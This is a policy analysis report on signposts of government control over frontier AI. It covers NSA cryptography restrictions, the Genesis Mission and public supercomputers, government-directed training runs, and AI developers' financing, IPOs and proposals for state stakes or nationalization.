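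The controls failed partly because the mathematics was already in textbooks, and foreign companies could use it to build products that their American competitors could not sell. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years without charging him, while MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while the government held copies of the keys, but hardly anyone wanted one. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but by early 2000 the government had given up most of the controls.

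The NSA has some advantages that it lacked in the 1990s. The new methods are unpublished and, as far as is known, only a few companies have them. Finding them took frontier models, and exploiting them may take a great deal of computing power. Buyers in the 1990s wanted strong encryption for ordinary business, but few legitimate customers need a tool for breaking it. The government's public aim is also easier to support, because it now urges everyone to adopt stronger encryption, whereas it once wanted the world to use encryption it could break.

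But secrecy could also fail faster than it did in the 1990s, when an exporter needed a copy of the program or the skill to write one. A foreign laboratory now needs only a model about as good as those the Americans used, and every leading developer is trying to build one for other reasons. If a Chinese company published the weights of such a model, anyone could search for weaknesses without an account with an American company, and the limits on commercial users would accomplish very little.

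The first-look proposal has a closer precedent in the early 1980s, when the NSA invited academics to submit cryptography papers before publication. Submission was voluntary, and researchers who disagreed with the agency could publish anyway. A mandatory version would face a stronger constitutional objection, because courts are deeply suspicious of rules that require official approval before publication.

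### Clearance requirements: level 1

The score for clearance requirements rises from 0 to 1 because a government agency has reportedly made a proposal to the companies, which goes further than the outside proposals of 2024. But nobody is known to have lost a research job for lacking a clearance.

The proposal is also much narrower than the signpost, which concerns clearances for work on frontier models in general. Even a permanent NSA rule would raise the score only to 2 if it covered cryptography alone, because most frontier research would stay open to uncleared staff. The score would reach 3 only if the people who train or modify leading commercial models needed clearances. An early sign would be companies asking for US citizenship in advertisements for ordinary research jobs.

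The pause does not count towards this score because the NSA reportedly asked companies to stop the work whether or not their staff had clearances. None of the six signposts covers government power over what a company researches. If one did, it would be at level 2, because the government has apparently stopped one line of research at three companies for a limited time.

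## The Genesis Mission and other government-run AI computing

The NSA could stop cryptography research at three companies by asking, but to train a frontier model itself, the government would need a very large computer, staff who know how to train models on it, and years of funding. No government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model on a machine it controls. The US government's largest public effort in AI computing is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. A year later, the mission had one new machine running, and a private company was training the mission's best-known model.

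### What counts as a government-directed training run

A frontier training run is government-directed if the state sets its purpose, pays for it, controls the computer it runs on and keeps the weights afterwards. A state that pays for a run but leaves the weights with a company is buying a service, and a state can get weights by downloading an open-weight model without learning how to train one. The run must also be at frontier scale, because public universities regularly train small models.

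Falcon 180B is among the closest attempts by a government to build a frontier model. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released it in September 2023. The state set the goal, funded the work, and held the weights, which it also published, but the institute trained the model on Amazon's cloud. Training took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a fifth of the usual estimate for GPT-4.

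Switzerland's public universities released Apertus in September 2025, after training it on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer. If a public university counts as the state, Apertus meets all four conditions. But its training used only about 6 × 10^24 operations, and leading companies had already trained models with more than 10^26.

### What the Genesis Mission is for

The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It does not mention AGI, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had wanted the United States to race towards a year earlier. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers with commercial clouds, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories in one platform. Scientists would use the platform to train "scientific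 foundation models", which learn from data in a field such as materials science or fusion, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

Genesis could still become more like a frontier programme. The order calls for computers that can support "large-scale model training", and the challenges announced in July 2026 include faster design of weapons systems. A future president could give the laboratories a more general aim without creating a new institution. For now, though, the government has given Genesis a purpose other than frontier AI.

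The order provided no money. The Department of Energy announced the first $320 million in December 2025, mostly for national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). It added $159 million for second-phase projects in October 2026, according to Graham (*Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). By then there were 297 first-year projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

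The largest figure for federal money is the more than $5 billion in commitments that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of in July. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports the figure without a breakdown. It is about what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, and roughly two and a half days of the investment that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. Some of the money may not be new. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

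Companies are providing a large part of the Genesis Mission's resources. In October, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*). Companies also took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities or national laboratories did. Credits are useful to scientists, but they give access to the companies' own products, and the government owns nothing more once they run out.

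### The national laboratory machines

The Department of Energy has announced four main machines for AI at two of its laboratories.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Main partners | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | More than 4,000 from AMD | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | A later AMD generation | AMD, HPE | Due in 2028 |
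| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 from Nvidia | Nvidia, Oracle | Due in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 from Nvidia | Nvidia, Oracle | Planned |

According to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026), Lux was running by 20 November, before any other Genesis supercomputer. So Equinox was presumably not yet in service, although NVIDIA (2025) had expected it in the first half of the year. Lux and Discovery are part of a single $1 billion deal with AMD, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). The deal is worth about a seventh as much as the hardware in xAI's Colossus.

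Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs Lux for the Department of Energy, and AMD is paying part of the cost. Genesis projects get half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node has eight AI chips). The other half goes to paying users from the public and private sectors. AMD will use some of that half for its own development and testing, and will offer some to new partners.

#### What these machines could train

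A rough calculation shows whether a machine could handle a frontier run:

training time = operations needed / (peak speed × share of peak achieved)

Lux can do 2 × 10^19 operations a second in the 8-bit format that developers often use for training. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, can do about 9 × 10^19. It has about 44,500 AMD chips and was the largest public machine suited to AI in early 2025. Solstice should reach about 5 × 10^20. The table assumes that a long training run achieves a third of peak speed and uses the whole machine.

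| Size of run | Lux | El Capitan | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (reporting threshold in the 2023 order) | 6 months | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| 10^27 operations | 5 years | 1 year | 10 weeks |
| 2 × 10^29 operations (possible by 2030) | 950 years | 210 years | 38 years |

The last row uses a projection from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). All these times are optimistic, since hardware fails and some parts of training don't work well in 8-bit arithmetic.

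Lux is too small. The half of its time reserved for Genesis would supply about 8 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is not enough to complete a single training run at the 2023 threshold. Lux has the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, or 0.6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Even a government with enough hardware for a frontier training run may have to displace other work to use it. The US government's El Capitan could do a training run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks, but its main job is to simulate nuclear weapons, and its owners would have to put that work aside. Most large public machines have a similar problem, since hundreds of research teams share them and a frontier run needs most of the machine for weeks or months. The experiments before the final run would take even more computing time.

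Solstice would be the first Genesis machine big enough for serious work on large general-purpose models. Its chips are equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of OpenAI's total in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* puts its power at 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the power of Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle. If Nvidia and Oracle pay for part of Solstice and receive part of its computing time, as AMD does with Lux, the government's share would be even smaller.

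In early 2025, the privately owned Colossus already had 200,000 chips, while the government's El Capitan had 44,500. Public laboratories also have to buy hardware in the same market as the companies. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reports that the Top500 ranking of November 2026 had the fewest new systems in 33 years, while AI data centres were buying up new hardware. Lux entered that ranking in 14th place, and a Chinese machine was first. However, the Top500 measures the high-precision arithmetic used in simulations, so a machine's rank is weak evidence of whether its owner could train a frontier model.

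### Genesis-Science-1

The largest model publicly connected with Genesis is Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy and Arcee, a small American company, announced in July 2026. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model in the trillion-parameter class (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights), due for open release before the end of the year. Scientists would use it to modernise old code, run simulations and analyse experiments, and people would approve decisions on safety and publication.

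Arcee "has secured the compute", trains the model, and builds the software around it. Government scientists help choose the problems, supply data and judge whether the results are sound. The new model is based on the next generation of Arcee's Trinity models, so the company also sets much of the design.

The Department of Energy therefore helps set the purpose, but it does not appear to control the computer used for training, and how much it is paying is not public. It will have the weights, but so will anyone else who downloads them. The run probably isn't at the frontier. Arcee's previous large model was a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. A trillion-parameter model of this kind can take far less compute to train than its size suggests.

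A national laboratory still gains more control over the model than a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT would give it. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that laboratories may need to keep one version for years, adapt it to a specialised field and run it on their own systems. Some of their scientists will also practise preparing data and retraining the model. That would be a better start towards capability than the Pentagon got from Claude, although Arcee would keep most of the experience from a large training run.

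The government is also using several suppliers for this work. In May it chose Reflection AI, another American developer of open-weight models, as a model provider for the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) has invited companies, universities and research institutes to contribute models and data to a family of open models. A later model in that family would meet three of the conditions that Genesis-Science-1 fails or only partly meets if the department paid for the training run, did it on Solstice and led the training itself.

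### Training on classified data

The Pentagon reportedly plans for AI companies to train versions of their models on classified data. This would go further than Claude Gov, which Anthropic itself adapted before delivery. A company would presumably start with a finished commercial model and continue training it in a secure facility on secret material such as intelligence reports or sensor data.

Such a project could meet all four conditions for the additional training. The Pentagon would choose the purpose, pay for the training, and control access to the facility, even if a cloud company owned the chips. It might well keep the weights too. A model can repeat parts of its training data, so officials would be very unlikely to let a company put one trained on military secrets back on its commercial servers.

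But this would not be a government-directed frontier training run, because the company would already have done the expensive and difficult part for its own reasons and on its own machines. When a better commercial model came out, the Pentagon would need the company's permission to start again from it. The Pentagon would gain a valuable model and probably some training skills, especially if its own staff did part of the work, but whether they would is not public.

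### Private data centres on federal land

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private companies to build AI data centres and power plants on: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Developers get help with permits and land that often has good power connections. They pay for the buildings and chips, and decide who uses them.

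At Oak Ridge, location is a poor guide to who controls a computer. A public laboratory there runs Lux and decides how Genesis projects use their half of it. A company could lease land from the government a few miles away on the same federal reservation and run a data centre with fifty times as many chips, without taking instructions from the laboratory.

President Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure would have required developers leasing federal sites to follow security rules and evaluate the national security implications of the models they trained there. This would have given officials modest control without the government owning any chips. President Trump revoked the order that July and replaced it with one meant to speed up permits. The government still uses federal land to get data centres built, but it asks companies for less in return, which shifts control slightly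 towards them.

Future leases could reserve computing time for the government or let it take over capacity in an emergency, which would put a privately owned data centre partly under state control.

### Public machines in Europe and Britain

Europe already has a larger public AI machine than Lux. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Union and German governments paid for it. On the same assumptions as in the table above, it could complete a 10^26 run in about ten weeks, but it serves many research groups, and nobody has announced plans to devote it to one model for that long.

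The European Union's seven planned gigafactories would be much bigger. If each held 100,000 H100-equivalents, the minimum in the earlier plan for five sites, together they would hold 700,000, or 40% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But a single frontier training run would be hard to spread over seven sites, and the sites won't all open at the same time.

The gigafactory plan is even further behind the companies in spending. The seven sites are planned to cost about €30 billion, or about $35 billion at $1.15 to the euro. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $2 billion a day in 2026, so the whole plan equals about 17 days of their spending. It is unclear whether the €30 billion includes private investors' money. Under the earlier plan, public funds would have covered about a third of the cost. If €30 billion were only the public third, the total would be €90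 billion, or about seven and a half weeks of the four companies' spending.

Private participation also affects who decides how the computers are used. If public bodies received computing time in proportion to a one-third contribution, they would control about 230,000 H100-equivalents across all seven sites, close to the size of Solstice. That would be enough to train a respectable European model, but Europe would still need a team to do it, and officials have mostly described the gigafactories as a service for European companies and researchers.

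Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. Its 5,448 Nvidia chips amount to less than 1% of the H100-equivalents SpaceXAI was using that December. The British government has said it wants to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. A twentyfold expansion of Isambard-AI would provide about 110,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of one gigafactory. This is a sensible size for the machine's purpose, which is safety testing and academic research.

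### A classified track or a public project

Some writers expect governments to play a much larger role in AI whatever these programmes achieve. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that AI for national security will split permanently from commercial AI, as earlier technologies with military uses did. The classified branch would have its own data and rules, and would develop capabilities hidden from the public. In Grogan's view, nobody has to plan this split, because governments eventually take authority over any technology that changes the balance of power between states. Open-weight models make this easier because a supplier cannot withdraw a model once the government holds its weights.

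The Pentagon's plans for classified training are good evidence that government models are getting separate data and rules, and Claude Gov was an early step in that direction. The NSA's request to pause cryptography research is further evidence, because it moved a sensitive subject out of public view. But the evidence for a permanent split between government and commercial models is weak. Claude Gov was a version of a commercial model, and commercial companies supplied most of the models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon. As long as each classified model starts from the latest commercial one, the two lines will keep returning to a common base. A permanent split would require the government to train its own base models, or a company to stop selling its best models to the public.

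Grogan's paper also claims that open models have reached frontier performance and that training large models is no longer a lasting advantage. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that reportedly cost under $6 million to train. That figure leaves out earlier research and buying the hardware, which make up most of the cost of a frontier programme. By late 2026 the strongest models were still closed. If training had become so cheap, one would expect some government to have trained a leading model by now, since $6 million is a small fraction of what Genesis has already awarded.

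Belfield assumes the opposite, that ever larger and more expensive training runs will keep improving the models. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Since almost no company could pay for that, the United States and its allies could carry out frontier runs with companies at a few heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, add money if it went well, then bring in the remaining frontier projects and finally negotiate with adversaries. Members would join partly to get access to scarce chips.

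Belfield thinks such a partnership would be more legitimate and secure than a project run by one state or by the big technology companies, and less likely to start a hostile race. The argument has some force, because allies with a share in the project would have less reason to build a rival. But the financial part is weaker now. The four large American companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in a single year, so they can afford a programme costing hundreds of billions while investors remain willing. Governments may still want a joint project for security reasons, but the companies don't yet need one to pay for the next generation of models.

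There is hardly any evidence that governments are moving towards an allied project. The Genesis order directs officials only to look for opportunities for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate". Nobody has announced even the pilot agreement that Belfield's plan begins with. The June export order is evidence against such a move, because it cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing Anthropic's models.

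Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to make a centralised American AGI project safer, without predicting or recommending one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Teams would report on dangerous abilities at regular intervals and each time they scaled up training by a set amount. Urgent warnings would go through a separate channel, modelled on a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

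These features can help test claims that Genesis is a secret AGI project. The order has no such board, no pause rule and no thresholds for dangerous abilities. It requires one report a year to the president, on matters such as the platform's status, publications and partnerships. This is what one would expect of a science programme. A careless AGI project might also lack safety features, so their absence proves little by itself. The small machines and modest budget are much stronger evidence that Genesis is not an AGI project.

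### Directed training runs: level 1; state data centres: level 1

Government-directed training runs stay at level 1 because officials and advisers have proposed them, but no government is known to have carried one out at the frontier. Falcon and Apertus were too small, and Genesis-Science-1 depends on Arcee for both compute and training. The score would rise to 2 if the Department of Energy used Solstice to train one large general-purpose model that it had planned and paid for, and that was close to the best of its time. The first sign would probably be recruitment, and a public laboratory hiring a hundred people with frontier training experience would be better evidence than another 100,000 chips.

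State data centres also score 1. Lux is running but is too small for a higher score, and Solstice, Discovery and the gigafactories are still planned or under construction. Solstice would justify a 2 if it opened at its planned size, a public body decided who used most of its capacity, and the computing power needed for frontier AI had not grown too much by then.

The score for data centres would have been 3 in mid-2023 but has fallen since. At that time, the Department of Energy's Frontier supercomputer still led the world in 16-bit performance, and the department had been building machines at or near the top of the ranking for years. It has since added a faster machine, El Capitan, but companies' computing capacity has grown so much more quickly that none of the department's machines is now large enough for frontier AI work.

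## Funding stress and proposals for government stakes in AI companies

Companies can outbuild the national laboratories only while investors keep funding their data centres. If that funding stopped, a government might rescue a frontier developer and could ask for control in return. Investors were badly frightened in autumn 2026, but the leading developers could still raise money. None of them needed a rescue that year, and the politicians who proposed state shareholdings mostly wanted the state to share in the gains.

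### Why a funding squeeze could hand capability to a state

Developing a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and within months a newer model greatly reduces what customers will pay for it. Data centres take years to build, and their owners want tenants to sign multi-year contracts. Developers therefore commit to fixed payments into the 2030s and rely on revenue from models that don't exist yet to cover them.

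Long-term computing contracts work as long as the developer's revenue grows faster than the payments. If growth slows, the developer can't easily cut computing, its biggest cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the total for seven of Anthropic's computing contracts at $630 billion, 70% of which can't be cancelled. Anthropic can buy computing power at shorter notice, but at a significantly higher price.

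A developer in financial trouble could renegotiate with its suppliers, sell shares at a lower price, or sell itself to a cloud company before turning to a government. Government money becomes likely only if these options fail, which would probably take an industry-wide slump.

In such a slump, the private investors who would usually rescue AI developers could be in trouble too, because many of the developers' biggest investors are technology companies that depend on AI spending. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March.

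### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic is the best worked example because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion available, including cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

That sum would cover about 18 years of Anthropic's operating losses at the 2025 rate. The company lost more than $8 billion on operations in 2025 and about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Its headline loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 came mostly from an accounting rule about notes that investors can convert into shares.

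The commitments are a much bigger threat. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the filing's total of $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, and nearly half of the total before the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). If investors stopped providing money, a simple formula would show how long Anthropic could keep paying:

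years left = money available / (yearly commitments + other yearly costs − yearly revenue)

If "nearly half" means $440 billion, the commitments average about $114 billion a year after the first year. Costs other than computing were about $5 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $20 billion. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. The table also counts the November share sale. Anthropic (2026) reports that the sale raised about $91.6 billion from the public and $26 billion from seven chip and cloud companies, before fees.

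| Revenue after September 2026 | With $146.6 billion (before the share sale) | With $264.2 billion (after the share sale) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | 2.9 years | More than 4 years |
| Halves | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| Stops completely | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |

Even the top row is pessimistic, because Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. The company could also avoid some payments, since about $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or come with termination rights. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of likely computing payments outside the total, and banks might not honour a credit line in a panic. Anthropic could probably go two or three years without new investment before it needed government support.

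OpenAI looks more exposed, though it has published less. Its leaked 2025 accounts, as summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. A weak stock market could therefore delay both OpenAI's listing and Amazon's money.

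### The falls of autumn 2026

The worst day was 5 November, just after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the main chipmaker index fell about 12.3%, its largest one-day fall since March 2020, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* (2026). Nvidia lost about 9% and AMD about 17%. The cloud firm CoreWeave had lost half its value since early October.

One of investors' fears was that the new Congress and local governments would restrict data centre construction. The bank UBS estimated that moratoriums on construction could affect about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028. Governments can therefore unintentionally weaken private funding by making data centres harder to build.

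The market steadied the next day but did not fully recover. According to the financial site 24/7 Wall St., the chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November. By Xinhua's figures, another fall on 4 December left the Nasdaq slightly below its close on the day of the November crash.

The negative free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta is a weaker sign of distress than it sounds, because both companies have very profitable advertising businesses and chose to spend the money. They could return to positive cash flow by building less, but developers that rent computing power from Alphabet might then have to wait longer for it.

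### Whether developers have failed to raise money

No leading developer is known to have failed outright. After the crash, three large investors expected Anthropic to accept a valuation below the $1.5 trillion it hoped for, and one thought it might be closer to $1 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *美股大跌冲击Anthropic上市计划* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi lowered the odds of a 2026 listing from nearly 90% to under 60%.

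Two weeks after the crash, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), above the price range it had set and at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It was the largest share sale in history, and the price rose on the first day of trading (CBS News 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Investors still valued the company somewhat lower than expected in October, when Tully wrote of a valuation between $1.8 and $2 trillion.

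OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. In October it was reportedly close to raising $30 billion to fund it until its own listing (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*). By 6 November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At the start of December OpenAI extended the round, which was still incomplete and now had a target of $20 billion (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, citing the Financial Times). But OpenAI is selling shares at a valuation nearly 50% higher than in March, so it is not short of willing investors and may be asking too high a price.

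Smaller companies had more trouble. According to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026), Anthropic's was the only big technology listing left on the autumn calendar. If this continues, frontier work may concentrate in fewer companies.

### OpenAI's "backstop" remark

The idea of federal support became a public controversy a year before these falls. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make borrowing for AI chips cheaper. Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

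Sam Altman added the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, who was still at the White House, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had at least five leading developers and that others would replace any that failed.

The retraction was narrower than it first seemed, since Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In late October the company had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres. OpenAI had evidently considered how public money could lower its costs, but that does not mean it was running out of money. In March 2026 it completed the largest funding round in its history without a federal guarantee.

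Sacks's answer works well for the failure of one badly run company, whose staff and customers could move to a competitor, but it doesn't help much if several developers lose access to funding at the same time.

### What control each kind of support brings

State support can take several forms, and the size of the cheque is a poor guide to how much control comes with it.

| Form | What the government provides | Control it brings | Example |
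|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay lenders if the company defaults | Whatever conditions the guarantee contains | Chrysler, 1980 |
| Purchase commitment | Orders or a minimum price for several years | A large customer's influence | MP Materials, 2025 |
| Passive shares | Money for shares with restricted votes | Very little | Intel, 2025 |
| Shares with full votes | Money for ordinary shares | Depends on the size of the stake and the company's charter | Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen |
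| Takeover in insolvency | Money to buy the business from its creditors | Choice of directors and managers | General Motors, 2009 |

A loan guarantee costs the government nothing unless the company defaults, and lenders charge less interest because they take less risk. If a guarantee lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points, the developer would save $2 billion a year. The government could ask for a lot in return. For example, when Congress authorized loan guarantees for Chrysler, it made the company's workers and lenders accept concessions and set up a board to supervise the guarantees.

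With a purchase commitment, the government promises in advance to buy computing time or AI services. This gives it the influence of a big customer, but that may not include the right to set the terms, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic.

#### The Intel stake

The closest precedent for a government stake in an AI developer is the US government's stake in Intel, the chip maker. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10% of the company, two weeks after President Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive resign. Gillman's *House Defense Production Act Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* lists this among several such stakes.

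Intel announced a price of $8.9 billion, all of it from federal awards that the company had won but not yet received. The government paid less than the market price for its shares, and the deal gave it little formal power. It got no board seat or special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The exception is a warrant to buy another 5% at a fixed price, which the government can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This discourages Intel from selling them.

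The same year, the government got more power from a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, for which it paid nothing. The Trump administration could block the steelmaker's sale to a Japanese company, so it was able to make its approval conditional on a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters.

The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with an AI developer. The administration was able to turn promised grants into shares because Congress had already set the money aside for chip factories, and no comparable fund exists for frontier models. The sum was also small by the AI industry's standards, since Intel's $8.9 billion would cover about 47 days of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year.

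#### Shares without votes

A large stake may also carry few votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so a government could buy every ordinary share and still be outvoted. A trust with no financial interest in the company generally chooses a majority of the directors. The chip and cloud companies that invested $26 billion in November received nonvoting shares.

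In a crisis, the charter would matter less than how badly the company needed the money. In March 2009, the US government made General Motors' chief executive resign as a condition of further loans, although it did not yet own the company. It took about 61% of the shares that summer, after the company went bankrupt.

A developer like Anthropic or OpenAI would be harder to rescue that way, because it rents most of its hardware and its researchers can leave. A government that bought such a developer would gain its capability only by also keeping the staff and paying for the data centres.

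### The equity proposals of 2026

In 2026 the debate turned to government stakes in companies that were doing well. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that on 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in leading developers, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A few days later he said he would invite 12 to 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public".

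OpenAI had been promoting a version of this idea. Altman first raised it with the administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund". Under the arrangement discussed in June, OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and any gains could go to citizens. A donation costs taxpayers nothing, but it would not help a developer that was running short of money.

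Senator Bernie Sanders went much further and called for the government to take 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times reports that he wanted a 50% tax on their stock. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $625 billion at its latest valuation. Taking half of Anthropic would still leave its founders with most of the votes, unless the law also changed the company's charter.

Supporters of a government stake in AI companies say citizens should share in the profits because public research helped make the models possible and public policy protects the companies. They also think a stake would give the government some influence over how companies use powerful systems.

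Opponents reply that the government would profit from companies it regulates. For example, if it had owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic in June 2026, its order that month taking Anthropic's best models off the market could have raised the value of its OpenAI shares. Smaller developers would also have reason to doubt that the government would treat them equally.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation, to ease political pressure. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) argues that Trump was demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. It also asks who would protect the public if the shares turned out to be overvalued.

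The timing fits this suspicion. The reported offer came less than a week after OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and three months after investors gave the company $122 billion. But Altman had been suggesting something similar for more than a year, so the pressure in June can't fully explain the offer.

In June, Anthropic was not in talks about a government stake, according to Tech Times. No American government stake in a frontier developer has become public since. The terms of OpenAI's offer, including any voting rights, are not known.

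### Turning failed labs into national laboratories

In August 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the two companies may fail as investments, and that the government should take full ownership of them only if that happens. Their reason is that the companies' staff and products would still be useful to the public.

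Their economic argument is that models lose value quickly, which leaves little time to earn back the cost of training. They add that companies' earnings are also limited because the best models are much alike, business customers are learning to use them more sparingly, and open and Chinese models only a few months behind are free to download. Anthropic's accounts give this argument a little support, since price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth in the third quarter.

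Schneier and Sanders would split each failed company in two. The research and product teams would become something like a national laboratory, with Congress overseeing them. The data centres would become regulated utilities under local or regional ownership, like many water systems. Public models could be open, carry no advertising and use only licensed training data. A single public programme could also avoid the waste of several companies training similar models at once. Shareholders and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

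Events in the following months went against Schneier and Sanders's premise. Anthropic brought in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and investors then bought a record amount of its shares. The pair could fairly answer that their plan describes what to do if the companies fail and gives no date, but it has no immediate use while investors are eager to buy shares.

Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that a collapse would not need a government response. One, who signs as AL, wrote that somebody would buy the remaining assets, and pointed to a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion. If a single developer failed, another company would probably buy what was left. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could all use Anthropic's researchers, for example, and already know its technology well.

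Another reader, Clive Robinson, did not trust the current administration to run the laboratories for the public good. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress for democratic control, but most of the government's decisions about AI in 2026 came from the president and his officials, partly under rules they kept secret. Public ownership would give such officials more power unless Congress wrote strong limits into the law. A third reader, Winter, shared Robinson's distrust but thought other countries could run such enterprises well.

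The pay rule could also defeat the plan. If only one developer failed, competitors would offer its researchers far more than the civil service could, and the government would be left with an ageing model. The plan would work better if the whole industry collapsed, because private salaries would fall.

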